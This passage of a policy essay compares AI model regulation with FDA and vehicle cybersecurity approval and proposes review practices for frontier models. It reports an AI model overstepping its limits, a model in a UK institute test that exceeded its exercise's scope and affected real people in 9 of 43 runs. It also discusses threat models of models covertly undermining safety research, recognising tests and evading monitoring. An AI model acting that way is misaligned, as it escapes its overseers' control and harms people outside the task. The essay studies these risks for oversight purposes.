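The developer puts all this in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, the report is due before the model goes on the market. The developer also has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

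The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

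A developer can therefore file its Model Report and release the model without waiting for anyone to read it. The AI Office could still have the model withdrawn, but by then people may have been using it for months. The Office does not seem to have published an assessment of any Model Report, so outsiders can't tell how closely it reads them.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the copy of the law on GovBuddy, a legislation tracker. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

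A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the final law also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally.

SB 53 does not require a threat model by name either, and it lets the company choose its method. To comply with the law, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the EU chapter and secondarily on SB 53, so one document can probably serve both.

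When a company releases a powerful new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must give the state a confidential summary for models it uses only internally, as Anthropic explains in its endorsement of the bill. This matters because a developer's strongest model may be unreleased. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

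The state receives summaries of developers' assessments, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full versions or to stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but must first learn that it happened. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

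This is a fair description, although whistleblowers can be effective, as the Illumina settlement showed. SB 53 protects them from retaliation but, unlike the False Claims Act in that case, doesn't offer them a share of the penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's.

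Some differences remain. Developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a threat model required by name? | No, but the voluntary Code asks for "systemic risk modelling" | No | No |
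| Who reads the analysis? | The AI Office reads the Model Report | The public reads the framework and summaries; the state also gets summaries for internal models | Mainly the public, with a new state office overseeing developers |
| Can the authority demand more? | Yes, including access to the model | Not under SB 53 itself | The new office can write rules to carry out the Act |
| Can it stop a release? | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | No | No |

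In June 2026, Anthropic proposed letting governments block dangerous AI releases and requiring developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

### One published pathway to harm

Anthropic's threat model for biological and chemical weapons is one of the easier ones to follow. The company applied it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. The table presents the threat model in the same format as the earlier examples.

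| Part of the threat model | Anthropic's pathway |
|---|---|
| Actor | A person or small group with a basic scientific or technical education who wants a weapon |
| Steps | They ask the model for help; its answers replace an expert they don't have; they make or obtain a known type of weapon; they use it |
| Harm | Mass casualties |
| Capability threshold | The model could significantly help such people, compared with what they could do without it |
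| Safeguards against misuse | Automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges, and vetting of the few customers who need an exemption |
| Safeguards against theft | Tighter security for the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned |

The last row is there because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

Anthropic added the protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the model had improved enough on its tests that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" such help. This precaution resembles FDA's advice to assume the worst case when a lower rating is hard to justify.

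A reviewer could question each row. For example, the actor in this pathway has little training, so the threshold doesn't show how much the model might help a team of experts develop something new. Anthropic treats that as a separate threat model with its own threshold, which it revised in 2026.

### METR's review of the misalignment threat model

In another of Anthropic's threat models, the attacker is the AI itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes its models as of 15 July, considers what could happen if a model with wide access to an organisation's systems acted against the intentions of the people in charge. In one of the report's eight pathways, a model that helps with safety research undermines that research, and the company then relies on false results.

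The report argues in eight numbered claims that the risk is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misconduct is good evidence that there isn't any only if the models can't hide it. The seventh claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the eight pathways cover the dangers that matter. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

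Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

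Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they gave a different reason. They mainly credited the models' not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to keep the models' behaviour in line. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because the next model may be more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

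### Reviews of the research threat model

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but rejected Anthropic's argument, which relied partly on a survey about how people in the company used its models. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

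METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

By November, METR had much better access and could examine this possibility. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible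 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

The better access came with heavier redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

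### How independent the reviewers are

METR got access for these reviews through an arrangement with Anthropic, not under any of the three laws. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and it has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

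Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and its only authority over Anthropic is what the company chooses to give it. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that those staff would meet the independence rules for accountants.

METR can't fine Anthropic or delay a model, so the point about authority is hard to dispute. The point about independence has less support so far, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. Still, outsiders can't know whether a less friendly reviewer would have been harsher.

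In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic worry that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. A government reviewer would face the same problem. Companies report results on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. If so, an auditor could confirm every number in a risk report and still not know whether the model is safe.

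### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself. In August 2026 it published a report on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

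The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for models on general release. They had also deliberately given the model internet access, which was the institute's standard practice at the time but no longer is. The 9 runs therefore don't show how often customers would see such behaviour, but they bear directly on the misalignment threat model because they show that the model sometimes exceeded its instructions when it had the means.

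Anthropic had not reviewed the records of these runs when it published its August risk report, so the report's argument that known misalignment posed little risk did not account for them. Anthropic published its own analysis in October, alongside an independent report on the incident.

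## Which review practices would carry over to AI

None of the three AI laws makes developers wait for approval before they release a model. People have argued since at least 2023 about whether developers should have to wait, usually with FDA as the example. Most of that argument concerns FDA's approval of drugs and high-risk devices. FDA's cybersecurity reviews are a closer match for AI in one respect, because both involve attackers whose behaviour nobody can predict from statistics.

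### The argument over an FDA for AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made an early case for requiring approval before the most capable AI models go on the market. The institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that these models were at least as complex as Class III medical devices and potentially as dangerous. It argued that approval would give developers much more reason to provide safety information, because a regulator could block a sale.

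In response to the objection that no regulator yet knows what to ask for, the institute said that FDA gained much of its expertise by reviewing products. It suggested that an AI regulator could start with light approval requirements and strict transparency, then tighten approval as it learned. It conceded that high compliance costs could favour large companies, and that FDA assesses products for narrow uses, whereas these AI models have very broad ones.

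Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, were more doubtful. They set out the conditions that make approval work for drugs and found that AI met few of them. A drug is a single molecule, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it's unclear when the result counts as a new product. Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. For AI, nobody knows whether anyone can estimate those probabilities, and some harms may be ones nobody has imagined.

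Carpenter and Ezell considered this mismatch, along with the difficulty of enforcing the rules, perhaps the greatest obstacle to requiring approval for AI, but they did not rule it out. The US government could remove drugs from the market from 1906 but gained the power to review them before sale only in the 1930s, after scientific advances and several crises. AI regulation might similarly begin with reporting duties and develop into approval, though they warned that if the worst harms came before then, they could be hard to recover from.

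FDA already decides whether medical devices are secure enough without knowing the probability of an attack. The author infers from this that a lack of probabilities doesn't rule out approval, although regulators still need something else to measure.

Other work looked for intermediate steps. *Certified Safe* (2024) called for "earnest consideration" of approval and listed preparations that governments should make first. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo on a meeting of experts, noted that record-keeping makes companies examine their own work and gives authorities legal grounds to act later. Record-keeping would have both benefits even if regulators could not block releases.

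### Unofficial approval in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Within weeks, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. (Later versions of Fable are publicly available.)

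Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, described both cases in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and called the result a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Fable decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In June, ICLE warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review based on classified benchmarks could favour established companies and slow innovation.

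These complaints are mostly about an approval step with unclear rules, and critics disagree about what should replace it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants FDA-style approval, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys systems that pose certain dangers.

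By contrast, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends California's approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The paper argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Better evidence would help with both problems.

### Ten practices and their AI versions

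The AI versions in this table, and the details below about how they might work, are the author's inferences unless the text names a source.

| Practice | Problem it addresses for devices or vehicles | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum threat list, plus a duty to go beyond it | Manufacturers overlook known kinds of attack | A numbered list of ways a model could cause harm, and a duty to look for others |
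| Listed grounds for refusal | Manufacturers send too little for a reviewer to judge | Legal grounds for holding back a model, including insufficient information |
| Assumptions that favour the attacker | Manufacturers rely on somebody else's defences | Developers assume that misusers know how to get round common filters |
| A view of harm to many people | Analysts consider one device at a time | An account of what one flaw could do across all users |
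| Feasibility ratings | Past attacks don't predict future ones | Ratings of the time, skill and equipment a misuser needs with the model and without it |
| Tests focused on high-rated risks | Authorities can't test everything | A government tester repeats selected tests |
| Process certificate plus product approval | A company with good procedures can still analyse a product badly | An audit of the developer, then a review of each model |
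| Stopped clock | Reviewers would otherwise run out of time on an incomplete file | The review pauses until the developer answers |
| Annual confirmation | Safeguards weaken after approval | The developer tests its safeguards again and reports the results |
| Shared criteria | Authorities apply the same rule differently | Authorities show each other how they decide |

### What the threat model would contain

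The EU's Code of Practice already has a minimum list of four broad risks. Authorities could divide each into numbered entries, as Annex 5 does for vehicles, so that reviewers can quickly see what a developer has missed. Authorities would have to keep some entries confidential, because a detailed list of routes to a biological weapon would help people trying to build one.

Any list is also limited to what its writers have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The duty to go beyond the list partly remedies this. Annex 5 of Regulation 155 may help analysts do so, because it also lists possible effects of an attack, such as vehicle functions that stop working. AI analysts could similarly start with a harm, such as a city losing its water supply, and work back to the abilities a model would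 need to cause it.

**Assumptions that favour the attacker** work well for threats from misuse. A developer could assume that misusers know the published tricks for getting past filters, hold many accounts and combine the model with other software. But if the model itself is the threat, the developer can't assume the worst, because no safeguard would stop a model assumed able to defeat them all. The developer would have to assume abilities somewhat beyond those it has found in tests, and justify the margin.

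The practice of describing how many people could be harmed at once should carry over most easily. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2023 that many services are built on the same few models, so one failure could spread to all of them. A developer could describe what would happen if a trick for getting past its model's filters spread online within a day, or if a faulty update reached every hospital using the model. The developer may not know what its customers have built, but it could require those that run critical services to tell it.

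Feasibility ratings would let a developer describe a danger without guessing how many people will attempt it. For example, a model might reduce an attack from six months of an expert's work to a week of a beginner's. Developers can measure part of this difference by having beginners try a harmless version of the task, some with the model and some without. A small change in the time estimate could still change the rating, as it can for vehicles. The ratings also make little sense for a model that acts on its own, since it doesn't need to recruit an expert. In that case, the developer could rate the model's access to important systems, its ability to carry out each harmful step, and how easily monitoring would catch it.

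### Checking the developer and the model

A government tester with limited time could focus on the risks the developer rates highest but, as with vehicles, should also test some that it rates low. Carpenter and Ezell note an added difficulty with AI, which is that training may teach models to behave well in tests but not in actual use, so repeating a test could give the same wrong answer. They suggest supplementing tests of behaviour with studies of a model's internal workings and trials in more realistic settings.

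**A process certificate** would save time because AI companies release models so often. An authority could audit a developer's testing, security and monitoring once, then spend its time on what is new in each model. According to SmarterX, Ball wants government-certified auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework, instead of government regulation of individual models. This would avoid a queue of models waiting for approval, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would reduce that problem by having the government set common hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level.

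A regulator that approves products must define when a changed product counts as a new one. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must report changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or further assessment is needed. An AI developer could report retraining, new tools and weaker filters in the same way. This would not cover changes that customers make to their own copies of a model.

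Confirming once a year that filters still work would be too infrequent, because somebody may find a way past them the week after a release. A developer could instead confirm this every three months, and immediately after a serious failure. Enforcing this schedule would be harder than setting it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The authority could therefore make renewal of the process certificate depend on these confirmations.

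### Refusing, waiting and sharing criteria

A list of grounds for refusal would address the main complaint about the Fable decision. A developer would know in advance what could keep its model off the market, and a court could check whether the authority had followed its own rules. Insufficient information should be one of the grounds, since otherwise a developer might improve its chances of approval by testing less. In the United States, that ground could face a constitutional objection, because the government may have to justify each refusal itself if courts treat a model's output as protected speech.

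Pausing the review clock when a file is incomplete gives developers a reason to send complete files. But FDA's 180-day limit would be far too long for AI, because a rival might release two better models in that time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an initially voluntary review of up to 30 days by an industry-funded standards body, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. An authority could allow one pause within such a review and require its staff to list all their objections at once. Delaying a public release would not stop the developer from using the model internally, so the most dangerous internal uses would need their own review.

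Sharing criteria is harder for AI than for vehicles. Vehicle authorities must show each other their methods, whereas the US government has kept its framework for AI secret. Countries would also have less reason to examine each other's methods without a mutual-recognition treaty like the one for vehicles. Governments have some reason for secrecy, because developers could train models to pass a published test and some results could reveal new methods of attack. Governments could publish their criteria and keep the test questions secret.

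### A submission for a misuse scenario

Suppose a developer must get approval for a new model that is good at finding software flaws. Customers will use it through the developer's servers. The invented entry below covers one misuse scenario.

| Part of the entry | What the developer submits |
|---|---|
| Threat | M-7: criminals without security expertise use the model to break into a water company and demand a ransom |
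| Assumption | The criminals have ordinary accounts and don't know how to get round the filters |
| Pathway | The model finds a flaw in the company's remote-access software, writes an attack and helps the criminals reach the pumps |
| Harm | One town loses its water supply for a day; severity serious |
| Feasibility without safeguards | High: the model completed the attack on a simulated water company in 12 of 20 runs |
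| Safeguards | Filters block requests for help with attacks; staff review suspicious accounts |
| Feasibility with safeguards | Low: the filters blocked 980 of 1,000 harmful requests |
| Evidence | Test C-3, which ran the model without outside tools |
| After release | The company will test the filters again every year |

This threat model is better than many that FDA sends back. It has a specific threat, ratings before and after safeguards, and test results. A reviewer could still send the following letter.

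> We have stopped the review of your model. Please answer every item within 30 days. We will refuse approval if your answers do not give us enough information to assess the model.
>
> 1. **Attacker.** You assume that criminals don't know how to get round your filters, but they could copy a method from the internet. Please assume that they have one, or explain why they could not get one.
> 2. **Filters.** Your filters missed 20 of 1,000 requests. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 35 attempts has about an even chance of getting through at least once. Please tell us how many attempts a person can make before you suspend their accounts, including any new accounts they open.
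> 3. **Harm to many people.** You consider only one water company. Please tell us how many others use the same remote-access software, and what would happen if criminals attacked them all in one night. Please revise the severity rating if necessary.
> 4. **Abilities.** You tested the model without outside tools, but your customers can connect it to them. Please repeat test C-3 with the best tools available and explain why eight of the runs failed.
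> 5. **Modified versions.** You plan to let customers retrain the model on their own data. Please show that your safeguards still work after they do so.
> 6. **After release.** Please tell us what would make you test the filters before the year is up, who can suspend the model's access to security tools, and how quickly they can do it.

The reviewer found all six problems by reading the submission, without running the model. The calculation in the second item treats attempts as independent, but an attacker would learn from each refusal, so the true chance of success could be higher. The developer might reply that its staff suspend accounts after five attempts, which would be a good answer if it could also reliably stop the same people from opening new ones.

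The fourth item is the hardest to settle from documents alone. If the model succeeds in 19 of 20 runs with better tools, the reviewer learns that the original result was too low, but not the limit of what the model can do on harder targets.

### Where the analogy is weakest

A reviewer who sees a USB port on a diagram of a bedside monitor can ask what an attacker might do with it. Nobody can infer an AI model's abilities from its design in this way, so developers discover them by testing. If a model fails a test, that may only mean the testers didn't know how to draw out the ability. According to experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, there is also no settled science of assessing the most advanced models, and a certificate based on an assessment at one date doesn't work for a system that keeps changing.

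FDA can't predict everything a drug will do from its molecule either, so it relies on trials. Approving AI models based on tests is therefore reasonable in principle, but a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being tested. Reviewers can at least examine the design of the system around a model, including accounts, filters, connected tools and access to the weights, much as they would examine a device. Five of the six items in the letter concern either these safeguards or the developer's assumptions about attackers and harm.

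**Released weights** are a more serious problem. The government could end public access to Fable because customers had no copies of it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no authority can get them back, so review before release is more valuable. FDA advises rating a device for its whole life, and a developer could do the same for a model by assuming that its filters will be removed and attackers' tools will improve. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, to give testers time to find dangerous abilities.

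One country's review can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model. Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries with looser rules could attract developers, and they consider international minimum standards more important for AI than for drugs. They also note that competition between regulators does not always weaken standards. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA, then moved towards its stricter approach.

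Governments would also struggle to find enough reviewers. The Council on Foreign Relations piece calls people who can test advanced models the scarcest resource, and most of them work in industry. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but an AI authority would need far fewer because only a small number of companies train the most capable models. It could charge those companies fees to pay for staff. The US framework proposal would place independent examiners inside AI companies, so they would already know a developer's methods when a new model arrived. But examiners who work alongside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to challenge them.

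A short review is less of a problem if an authority has already audited the developer. Italy's vehicle authority allows 17 days to review a vehicle after a separate audit of the manufacturer's processes. A 30-day AI review could work the same way if the developer ran most of the tests before the review began.

The analogy with medical devices and vehicles is weakest for threats from the model itself. An AI developer might create a more capable attacker each time it releases a model, whereas an insulin pump manufacturer doesn't do so by releasing a new pump, even if attackers get better at hacking pumps over time. A safeguard's success against a developer's last model is therefore only limited evidence that it will work against the next one. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of what those models could not yet do.

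A reviewer could require new ratings for every model and ask testers to act as a hostile model, using the same access and trying to evade the same monitoring. This would reveal some weak safeguards before a model could exploit them. But testers can try only the methods they think of, and a more capable model might find others.
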